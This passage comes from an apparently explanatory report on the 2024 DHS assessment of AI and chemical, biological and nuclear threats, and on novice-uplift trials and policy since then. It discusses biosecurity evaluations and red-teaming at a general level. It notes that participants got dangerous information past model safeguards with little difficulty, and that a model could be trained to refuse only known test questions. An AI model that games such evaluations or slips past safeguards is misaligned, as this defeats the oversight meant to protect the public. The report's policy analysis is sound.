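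She told FedScoop that one could extrapolate from the speed at which models were improving. People compared ChatGPT to having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder, and some expected later models to be more like a graduate student. She estimated that the risk of someone turning a design on a screen into a physical weapon was three to five years away. Assessing current and future capabilities together was reasonable for a technology changing this fast, but it makes the conclusions harder to check. A forecast that models will "likely" make attacks easier may take years to test, while a claim about what they can do today can be tested now.

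The office gave less attention to open models, whose weights anyone can download. Callahan told Nover that her staff had "talked a little bit about open-source" but had not made it the focus, because she cared more about the data a model was trained on. The order's instructions to DHS covered the "publication" of models. The order also assigned the Department of Commerce a separate report on models with widely available weights, due three months after the DHS report, but Callahan did not mention this as a reason.

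### Whether anyone tested the models

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, told DHS to "consult with experts" in order "to evaluate AI model capabilities". The wording allows the department to test models itself, by putting questions to them and grading the answers, or to ask people who have already done so. CSET took it to mean an assessment "through consultation with experts".

Officials' public accounts describe interviews and rounds of comment but mention no tests that DHS ran for the report. When Callahan compared ChatGPT to a student, she began with "they say", which suggests that she was passing on other people's judgment. She did not say whether her staff accepted the invitations to look at companies' development work. Her office later recommended that the government leave the red-teaming of private models to their developers and give them benchmarks for it. If the office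 had tested the models itself, it would be a little odd for it to then advise against the practice, or to not mention the tests while it was trying to prove its worth to Congress.

DHS could still have run tests and classified the results, or promised a company not to disclose them, but the office more likely relied on tests by others. The companies had promised to red-team their models, and both they and the outside evaluators probably had results to discuss. Open sources do not show which results they shared, which versions of the models these covered, or whether DHS saw the models' answers rather than a summary. Nor do they show whether anyone had tested the specialized biological design tools. Callahan spoke of language model developers, whereas many of the tools that worried CSET are not language models.

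According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the biochemist Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of a dozen test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. No public account links this briefing to the DHS assessment. The briefing is evidence that a chatbot could supply such a recipe to an expert who knew what to ask for, but it does not show whether a novice could have obtained or used it.

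The government's own testing became public later. In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* listed new agreements under which two leading developers let the AI Safety Institute test major models before release. The Department of Energy had also used its new tools to test models for nuclear risks. By 2026 the government wanted more testing, and the Brennan Center reported that an order by President Trump set up a voluntary process for developers to submit models for classified testing.

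### What consultation could and could not do

The CWMD Office had 180 days and a shrinking staff, and the Energy Department's testing tools were not due until July, so it had little choice but to rely on consultation. Interviews could begin at once, while a new testing program would have required DHS to find equipment and specialists first.

The interviews also gave the office access to the companies. Section 4.4 did not give DHS any power to demand documents or test results, so it depended on developers who were willing to talk, and Callahan found them "very supportive". A company might well tell an interviewer about confusion in its safety work that it would leave out of a formal filing. Interviews were well suited to finding that developers were all doing something different, since testing a model would not have shown who was in charge of its safety.

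Several agencies enforce the laws that Callahan said might apply, including those on export controls, foreign investment, technology transfer, privacy and cybersecurity. The rounds of comment also made these agencies more likely to act on the findings, because they had helped to shape them. HHS, by comparison, had seen the 2006 BTRA only as a finished draft and later declined to rely on it. However, a text that many agencies have to accept may lose its sharper claims, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened here.

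The method's main weakness was that much of the information came from companies with a stake in the result. They knew the most about their models, but they also knew that DHS was about to advise the President on whether to regulate them. Callahan ended the assessment "more sanguine" than she began it. She told Nover that the technology was at an early stage, that developers were keen to cooperate, and that physically making a weapon remained hard. Her office knew enough about weapons to judge how hard they were to make, but its evidence of the developers' cooperation was mostly their own word and their conduct in meetings. In *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024), Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism official at the National Security Council, independently made much the same point about weapons, saying that AI would probably help more with research and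 design than with manufacture.

Ali also said it was unclear how much hostile states or groups would use such tools. AI companies are poorly placed to answer that question. The CWMD Office had an intelligence division that could have tried to answer it, but Callahan did not mention the division when she described how the office made the assessment.

Interviews are also hard to reproduce. An office that repeated the consultation would meet different people, or the same people a few months later, and would have to weigh their opinions again. By contrast, if a team asks a model 200 questions and publishes its grading method, another team can repeat the test on the same model and compare scores. The difference matters most for tracking change, because without a fixed measurement nobody can say how much more dangerous the models of 2025 were than those of 2024.

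Other agencies working under the order had trouble with measurement too. By January 2024 they had sent DHS assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. GAO found that none of these measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was. A DHS spokesperson told Nextgov (*DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats*, 2024) that the CWMD Office would add AI to its "established threat and risk assessments" in the future, which implies that it had not yet done so.

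### Submission and release

DHS announced on Monday, 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline, that it had submitted the report. The public accounts do not give the delivery date. In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), published the same day, the White House reported that the 180-day tasks had been completed on schedule.

The public received much less of the report than the President did. MeriTalk reported that DHS had issued only "select portions" of it, along with a fact sheet. The department's announcement, DHS (2024), included a link to "read the DHS report" that led to the fact sheet instead. Barr's story for ABC News, also from that day, called the report "released" in one sentence and mentioned "selected excerpts" in the next.

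In May, Callahan told FedScoop that the President's advisers had recommended making the report public. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* later connected the release to that advice. Neither article explains why the release took about eight weeks.

Sources disagree about when DHS released the full 24-page report. MeriTalk gives Friday, 21 June. Bloomberg Government, which says it was the first to see the report, wrote that DHS released it on Monday, 24 June, and ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats* also refers to a DHS statement on a Monday. DHS probably put the report online on the Friday and announced it after the weekend.

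## What the 2024 report found, and how the finding has held up

The 2024 report's main finding, in a passage quoted by Nextgov, was that AI tools may alter threats to the country over time, including by "influencing the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". DHS gave no probability or date, and because it wrote only that this "may" happen "over time", hardly any later event could prove the finding wrong. The narrower findings and the judgments that Callahan added in interviews are easier to check.

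### Barriers, laboratories and laws

DHS found that publicly available AI tools could make it easier for people to find information on how chemical and biological weapons are composed, developed and delivered. The order had left open whether to cover delivery, and DHS evidently chose to include it. According to Axios, the report described AI models that already helped scientists design new molecules and understand how proteins and toxins interact in the body. DHS worried that people planning an attack would get the same help.

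The department did not think the tools were reliable yet. Some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, produced false information or raised doubts about the validity of their data. DHS expected further development to improve their accuracy. Axios reported that some AI experts were less sure, because certain errors may be central to how the models work. If DHS was right, the unreliability that helped limit the danger in 2024 was temporary.

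An attacker would also need a laboratory. DHS considered laboratory access a remaining hurdle, but it warned about "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. Someone might use one to make weapon components without owning any equipment, and perhaps without revealing their identity.

DHS also wrote that "known limitations" in American biological and chemical security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with AI to make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended them. Including unintended outcomes went a little beyond the order, which asked about misuse. Callahan also told FedScoop that well-meaning people could cause harm by accident. In her interview with Nover, she mentioned one gap in the rules, the lapse of the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which had required security measures at plants that hold dangerous chemicals until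 Congress let them expire in July 2023.

According to FedScoop, DHS noted that the country had no "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research itself. In August 2026, Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that research on AI-designed biology was still outpacing regulation.

DHS also saw a risk in the developers' varied approaches to safety and their "inconsistent access" to experts on chemical and biological threats. A person looking for help with a weapon needs to find only one capable model whose developer did not test it properly.

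The report also listed many ways AI could help against these threats. AI might improve disease surveillance and diagnosis, trace an attack to its source, monitor compliance with weapons treaties or spot the signs of an attack before it happens. Some of this work had already begun, including the cargo screening and detection that Callahan had described to Congress.

Press accounts of the report give no figures for how well any of these uses worked, but governments have continued to invest in them. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a British laboratory that will use AI to strengthen defenses against biological threats, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. The laboratory is too new to show whether the investment will improve those defenses.

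### Three kinds of model

On the order's question about types of AI model, the report distinguished general language models, biological design tools and foundation models built for biology or chemistry.

General language models could give a little help to a very large number of people by collecting scattered information, explaining it to a beginner or suggesting why an experiment failed. The danger is mainly that they save time and reduce the need for expertise.

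Biological design tools are useful mostly to people who already know some biology, so fewer people could misuse them, but those people might make something new. MeriTalk reported that DHS put chemical retrosynthesis tools in the same high-risk group. These tools start from the molecule a chemist wants and work backwards to reactions that would produce it, so they are as useful for making a poison as for making a new medicine.

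Developers train foundation models for biology or chemistry on very large collections of scientific data. Other people can then adapt these models into many different tools, including some the developer never thought of, whereas an ordinary design tool may do only one job.

Researchers at the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, have since used a model of this kind to write complete genomes for new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The model, Evo 2, learned from roughly 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. The researchers used a virus that cannot infect people as a template. They built the most promising designs and watched new viruses multiply. Igiogbe (2026), in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?*, called these the first viable bacteriophage genomes designed by an AI.

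A blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages thought this overstated the achievement. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) compared the model to a chatbot that has studied 134 copies of a famous poem, receives its opening line and writes a variation on it. The chatbot knows the poem well but has not shown it can write poetry. This is a good objection to the claim that AI can invent a virus, but even a variation on a known virus has to work, and some of these did. The unreliability that DHS noted in 2024 is therefore less reassuring now, at least for small and well-studied genomes.

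The three categories have also begun to merge. When DHS wrote the report, it was reasonable to expect novices to use chatbots and experts to use design tools. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents, language models that carry out computer tasks for their users, now make specialized biological models easier for novices to use. The same agents can help experts generate and test far more designs.

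OpenAI sells a product that combines the categories. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October 2026, describes a life-sciences model that joins the reasoning of a leading language model to specialized tools and is offered to eligible laboratories. Anyone writing rules for biological design tools would now have to decide whether those rules cover GPT-Rosalind.

### Callahan's "not yet"

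Callahan gave the clearest summary of the danger on the Washington AI Network podcast of 1 July 2024, where she said her office had found that AI "has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier".

This seems to conflict with the report's warning about lower barriers and with the comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student, who would be some help. But she had also told FedScoop that this help was "mostly on the computer" and that nobody could yet turn it into something in real life. She probably meant that AI had not made it easier to produce a physical weapon, even if it had made reading and planning easier.

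Her forecast of three to five years was also about moving from work on a computer to work in a laboratory, which she said would still be hard, "hopefully". Three to five years from the May 2024 interview is between May 2027 and May 2029.

DHS based these judgments on consultation. Little published experimental evidence was available at the time, because public studies with human participants had mostly tested written plans and the ability to find information. AI developers and independent researchers have since produced more evidence.

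### What the developers decided

Since Callahan spoke, two leading developers have treated their own models as a high risk in biology. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one reason was the company's own trials, in which novices tried to plan the acquisition of a biological weapon and did notably better with the model's help. Researchers call this kind of improvement "uplift" and usually measure it against people who have only the internet.

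OpenAI rated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as "High" for biological and chemical risk under its own safety framework, and later gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating. The Next Web reported that OpenAI added safeguards for the GPT-5.6 models.

Extra safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so these decisions are evidence that the companies took the danger seriously, although a high rating also advertises a powerful model. The ratings are weak evidence of how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, because the trials behind them can be very small. Zhang and colleagues noted that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants.

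Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes a small trial with similar limits. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and the company compared the help they got from Beam with the help from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It graded the plans on 14 points, but nobody tried them in a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection presented the trial as only one piece of evidence and said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

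Unlike Anthropic's trials, Reflection's tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from a model that people could already use. This comparison is sensible for a company deciding on a release, but it can't show how much AI as a whole has added to the danger. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every one may pass such a test while the total danger keeps growing. The difference between the two companies' trials also suggests that DHS's complaint about inconsistent testing still applied two and a half years later.

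### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest public evidence on whether AI helps novices make things comes from a trial that Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

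The participants came to an equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They had received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

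| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Almost none of the participants completed the core tasks, and those with AI did no better than those without it. Taken at face value, this strongly supports Callahan. The participants used models a year newer than those she was discussing, without the usual filters, and worked in a laboratory that someone else had paid for. If AI made so little difference under those conditions, it is unlikely to have helped novices much in July 2024.

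However, the numbers are too small to settle the matter. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes than they saw, assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4 per cent of the AI group (about 31) would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

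The other results are more favorable to AI. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average and did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers monitored. The researchers later pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is probably the best single estimate of the effect. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely for those models and users.

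The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models also gave wrong answers, which novices often cannot recognize.

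The trial left out problems that a real attacker would have faced, which makes the low success rates more reassuring. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they did each task separately rather than as one continuous project. But an attacker might have longer than eight weeks, or more practice with AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues wrote that the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration and blind assessment would have made it difficult to influence the result.

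The AI group could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day of the trial and GPT-5 from 7 August, about two weeks before the end. The developers considered both models high-risk, yet most of the group still failed. This doesn't mean the companies were wrong to take precautions, because the trial measured how much AI helped an average beginner, while a company has to consider the most capable person who might misuse its model.

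### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect in a study without laboratory work. They tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology questions and computer tasks. Novices who could use several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

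The study had two groups of participants. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks. Each worked under only one condition and typically completed a single task, with up to 13 hours to do it.

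For four of the eight sets, the researchers also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study also had only a few dozen participants, all of whom knew whether they were using AI. Some had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack. A few found questions from two of the sets online, so the researchers ended data collection early for one of those sets. These problems could have inflated the fourfold difference, but they seem unlikely to explain it.

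The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. People evidently ignored good advice or did not know how to ask for it. If so, better training, or agents that need less direction, could increase the benefit even if the models' knowledge of biology did not improve. Almost 90 per cent of participants also reported little difficulty getting information that could be used dangerously, despite the models' safeguards.

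The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* dealt with growing cells and handling samples, while Zhang and colleagues dealt with knowledge and analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concluded from both that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. Callahan drew a similar distinction between the screen and real life. Her "not yet" holds up well for laboratory work by novices, but if she had meant it to cover work at a computer, it would have been wrong by mid-2025.

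Both studies were about biology, so neither tested the chemical half of her statement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, tested popular chatbots but does not help settle the question, because it covered conventional attacks and not CBRN weapons.

### From the screen to the laboratory

Callahan's forecast of three to five years depends on why novices failed in the laboratory. Better models may not help much if the novices lacked hands-on practice, but they could quickly remove the obstacle if the cause was bad advice from the models.

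A new analysis of the Active Site data suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organization RAND to read the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with AI. They looked at one of the three core tasks, which began with a planning step that required only a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this step, of whom 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. But only 29 people had made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and among them the success rate at the practical part could be as high as 41 per cent.

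The researchers also reported that AI models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. This is a plausible reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it can't replace one, because no novice used the newer models in a laboratory. The 29 people with workable plans may also have been more careful or more able than the rest. If so, correct advice would have helped the others less than the 41 per cent implies.

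Other SecureBio scientists have questioned how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. "Tacit knowledge" is know-how usually gained through practice rather than reading. Active Site's results give some support to this view. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a skill the organizers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But almost all of the people without AI failed to complete the whole sequence, so the argument is stronger for single skills than for a complete project. SecureBio staff also took part in the computer study and the reanalysis, so these three sources are not fully independent.

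Automation could also weaken the laboratory hurdle, as DHS warned when it wrote about cloud labs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, November 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. AutoDNA makes DHS's concern more concrete, because a user needs much less practical skill than in a normal laboratory. But people built the system, prepared its chemicals and dealt with several equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner points out that these demonstrations do not establish that a novice could use AutoDNA for dangerous work.

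As of December 2026, Callahan's estimate still looks reasonable. The period she named has not begun. The models' advice has improved and automated laboratories exist, but no public trial has shown AI taking novices through the whole laboratory process. Her "not yet" would be harder to repeat with confidence today, because the best evidence for it comes from models that are more than a year old. In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors called the result a snapshot of mid-2025.

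Before the results came out, specialists and people with strong forecasting records expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high. They had overestimated both the novices and the help they would get from AI. DHS relied largely on expert judgment in 2024, so this error is a reason for caution about its forecasts, including the ones that have held up so far.

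It is also uncertain how much the danger to the public would change if a trial found that AI helped novices more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts for a hypothetical future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense that the likelihood would rise less than novices' success, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and some of these outbreaks would be accidents or the work of experts.

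Experts may matter more than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. The account of the Active Site trial, also published as GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, recommends running pilot studies of how much AI helps experts and repeating trials like Active Site's every six months. It says the main obstacle to repeating the trials is finding people who can run them, not the cost.

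## What the report recommended and what was carried out

Biden had asked for advice on "regulating or overseeing" AI models. DHS made more than a dozen recommendations, nearly all of which companies, laboratories and agencies could follow without a new law. Mayorkas, quoted by MeriTalk, presented them as "longer-term objectives" that could guide later work across the government. The recommendations were not binding, so each depended on an agency or a company adopting it.

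### Testing and releasing models

DHS recommended that developers follow a standard framework for releasing models. They would evaluate each new model and let outsiders red-team it before release, then report any hazards found afterwards. The leading companies had already promised red-teaming in July 2023, but each did it differently, and a common procedure would make their results comparable. Reports after release would cover hazards the testers had missed, such as a way around a safeguard that users discover months later.

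The weak point of a voluntary framework is that the developer decides whether to delay the release of a model that does badly in testing, and its competitors may not wait. Outside testers also need access to unreleased models, which companies guard closely.

DHS also recommended evaluation standards for language models, with "questions or lines of questioning" and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop found the details unclear, but the standards would probably work like an exam. For example, specialists might write 100 questions about making and spreading a toxin, and decide that a model fails if it gives a usable answer to any of the ten most sensitive questions or to more than five of the other 90. A developer without a toxicologist could then check whether its model passed. "Lines of questioning" suggests that DHS was also considering harmless answers that become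 dangerous when combined. Callahan told FedScoop that AI could distill scattered information into a "mosaic".

Such an exam is hard to publish. The questions would show outsiders what the government considers most dangerous, and a developer could train a model to refuse only those 100 questions and still answer other dangerous questions. If the government kept the questions secret, fewer developers could use them.

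Companies have since set their own thresholds. OpenAI's "High" rating, for example, applies to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That threshold concerns what a model can do overall, while DHS wanted limits on its answers. It is also only one company's threshold, and DHS complained in 2024 that every company had a different approach.

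DHS recommended that the government support "granular release practices" for source code and model weights. Developers usually either keep their weights private or publish them for everyone. A more gradual release might begin with access through the company's own servers, then give vetted researchers the weights, and end with publication. The argument for gradual release is that a company can repair or withdraw a model while it runs only on its own servers, but can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

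The main objection to the graduated release of model weights, which DHS recommended, is that one cautious developer achieves little if another publishes a model that is nearly as good. In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the kinds of protections American companies use. American companies have adopted gradual release for models on their own servers and give some of the more capable systems only to trusted partners. It is less clear whether anyone has developed graduated practices for releasing weights.

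DHS also wanted developers to protect sensitive model weights from theft, leaks and reverse engineering by foreign governments and criminals. It suggested cybersecurity training and programs to detect disloyal employees. Companies largely share the government's interest in security, since stolen weights are also a commercial loss. In 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4, which includes measures to make the weights harder to steal.

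### Data, tools and laboratories

DHS proposed criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that could be used to train AI, or for protecting the data in some other way. Its example was sequence information associated with "pathogenicity or toxicity", meaning the genetic features that make an organism cause disease or produce a poison. If a sequence is left out of the training data, a model can't repeat it even when a filter added after training fails.

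However, vaccine researchers need much of the same data, and copies of already public data will remain after the original is removed. Callahan admitted that existing material on the internet would be "very hard to protect". Exclusion would therefore work best for unpublished data, which requires predicting which results will turn out to be dangerous.

She was more hopeful about specialized databases that are already behind a paywall or firewall. Their owners could adopt know-your-customer checks, like those banks use to find out who is opening an account and why. DHS suggested additional credentials for the high-risk databases. These checks keep the data available to scientists, but they add work for every legitimate user, and a qualified researcher with bad intentions would probably pass them.

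DHS recommended similar checks for "high-risk tools and services". It singled out biological design tools and chemical retrosynthesis tools, and proposed borrowing from Secure by Design, a federal program that urges software makers to build security in from the start. Cloud labs, which DHS had warned could let customers order experiments anonymously, are an obvious service to include. A cloud lab can check its customers because it runs their experiments. It is harder to check the users of a design tool that a university offers as a free download, since there may be no seller to do the checking.

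OpenAI now restricts GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to eligible laboratories, which is close to what DHS proposed, at least for one product. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthropic loosened the biological guardrails on its most powerful model in August 2026 after researchers complained that they were too strict.

The last proposal in this group was for biological laboratories to consider naming a responsible official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", the point at which a digital design becomes a physical substance. The official could, for example, ask what an AI-generated sequence is for before anyone builds it. Callahan explained the reasoning to Nover as "pathway defeat", in which the government puts obstacles at several stages so that an attacker who gets past one may fail at the next. The official would be useful against mistakes and rogue employees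 in established laboratories, but not against someone working alone outside them.

### Work for the government

DHS proposed a "safe harbor" for people who report a danger. The first part would ensure that a laboratory worker or supplier who noticed something odd knew whom to tell. Callahan compared it to the slogan "if you see something, say something". The second part would protect people who reported a problem from civil or criminal prosecution, even if they had accidentally created a new threat themselves. Without that protection, fear of prosecution could keep the people who know most about an accident from reporting it.

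The scope of the safe harbor is hard to set. Protection limited to honest mistakes would leave a frightened scientist unsure of qualifying, while unlimited protection could shield someone who was reckless. Callahan acknowledged that immunity from prosecution "may need regulation", which makes the safe harbor an exception to her office's preference for measures that required no new rules.

Outside testers who are good at evaluating AI may not know which chemicals, or which methods of spreading them, worry the government most. DHS proposed teaching them, provided they passed a background check or obtained a security clearance. This would make the tests much better targeted, but it would give more people sensitive knowledge. The checks could also exclude foreign researchers and small groups that can't wait months for a clearance.

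Testing AI models can reveal sensitive information, which raises the question of what should be secret. DHS wanted "common guidance among federal agencies on classification parameters" for AI and CBRN, so that one department would not classify a test result that another was ready to publish. Guidance for officials is fairly uncontroversial, but extending secrecy to private research would be controversial. The Atomic Energy Act already allows the government to classify sensitive nuclear research, and some policymakers have suggested treating AI research the same way. The First Amendment protects research publications as speech, so a ban on publishing them could well fail in court.

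DHS also wanted the government to add AI to existing plans, namely the implementation plan for the National Biodefense Strategy and National Security Memorandums 15, 16 and 19. The memorandums deal with biological threats, food and agriculture, and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. Adding a topic to a plan takes little effort and gives agencies a reason to budget for it. But GAO's review of DHS's own response plans had shown that officials may write a plan without using the risk assessments meant to inform it.

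Under two smaller proposals, agencies would include AI in the threat intelligence they regularly share with each other and with state and local officials, and one federal body would teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI can do. DHS identified its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, a group of outside advisers, as one way to share information and establish best practices.

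### Why DHS did not ask for new rules

Biden's order allowed DHS to propose binding rules for AI developers, and DHS had pointed out that the country had no overarching legal framework for AI research. But Callahan told Nover that her office was not asking for new authorities or regulations "in the first instance".

Her main reason was speed. She said that Mayorkas and Biden both regarded AI regulation as reactive, and that a rule would probably address "yesterday's problem". Later events give her argument some support. A regulation written in 2024 with separate duties for chatbots and biological design tools would already need revision, because the two kinds of model have begun to merge.

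She also thought existing law could do more than people realized. Export controls can keep a technology from going abroad, and the government can review foreign investments in companies that own it. A company that broke its voluntary commitments might face civil penalties. The agencies that enforce these laws have no "unified front", as she put it on the Washington AI Network podcast, but they can approach a problem from several directions.

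Callahan suggested to FedScoop that intellectual property law could apply if someone used copyrighted material to create a threat. That law is unlikely to deter someone prepared to build a chemical weapon. It would be more useful against a company that trained a model on a protected database without permission.

Under her plan, the government would first give developers detailed guidance, then use existing law where it could, and go to Congress "only after the gaps are identified".

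Callahan's warning about online advertising makes this plan look weaker than she intended. She said on the podcast that advertising companies had adopted voluntary privacy rules to avoid legislation, and that nobody could really enforce those rules. Government guidance could have made the rules less vague, but it would have done little about enforcement, since companies could have ignored clearer rules just as easily.

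One argument for binding rules is that they would put all developers under the same obligation. Without them, a developer that spends two months on safety tests may lose customers to one that spends two days, so even companies that favor testing have a reason to cut it short. A law could also let an agency demand test results, which DHS could not do during its assessment. Congress could require developers to test for CBRN risks and let an agency set the technical details, perhaps with an exemption from some of the procedures that make federal rules slow to change.

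However, an American law can't force a Chinese developer to test a model before posting its weights. There was also little to make compulsory in April 2024. The Department of Energy's evaluation tools were not yet due, and without agreed tests, each company could have interpreted a duty to pass them as it liked. So it was reasonable to start with guidance, but this required an institution that would last long enough to write the standards and notice when companies fell short of them.

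### The AI Safety Institute and the revocation

Callahan expected that institution to be the AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce. Government specialists would work with the institute to turn their knowledge of weapons into unclassified guidance that developers could apply, "without it being a specific recipe". In July 2024 she said that the effort was in its "early days" and that her office was still working on an implementation plan.

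DHS had advised the government to leave red-teaming to the developers, but the institute's 2024 agreements with two companies let it test their models itself. Testing by a government body has an advantage over guidance because officials see the results directly instead of relying on a company's summary.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how this ended the requirement for leading developers to share safety test results with the government. DHS had delivered its 2024 report nine months before the revocation, which did not release companies from their voluntary commitments. But the president who had asked for the recommendations was no longer in office to support them.

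The revocation also complicates the argument over binding rules, because the binding duty to share test results ended on the same day as the advisory parts of the order. A president had created the duty without Congress, so a later president could remove it without Congress. A duty in a statute would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

The loss of staff may have mattered as much. By the end of Biden's term, up to 30 White House staff worked on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post. The team shrank rapidly under Trump, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. Those who filled in later included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from the research organization RAND. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and removed all of the White House pandemic office's staff.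 It revived the office in spring 2026, when Ebola was spreading in Africa.

A White House official replied that the administration's commitment to addressing these risks was "clear and ongoing" and that Biden's policy on screening synthetic DNA had been inadequate despite the many staff who worked on it. The official did not answer questions about the staff cuts. The reply is partly fair, since a large team can write a poor policy. But Trump had ordered that a replacement be ready by August 2025, and none had appeared a year after that deadline.

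In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks it was to assess. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, gave CAISI the lead in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies with expertise in CBRN weapons. The Trump administration thus formally kept the part of Biden's arrangements that went beyond what DHS had recommended.

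It is unclear how much CBRN testing CAISI has done since, and CAISI's position is fragile. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that no statute authorizes the center and that it lacks appropriate funding. This criticism carries some weight because the institute is sympathetic to Trump. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington research group, had described a similar problem that November, saying that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up".

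### Access to models before release in 2026

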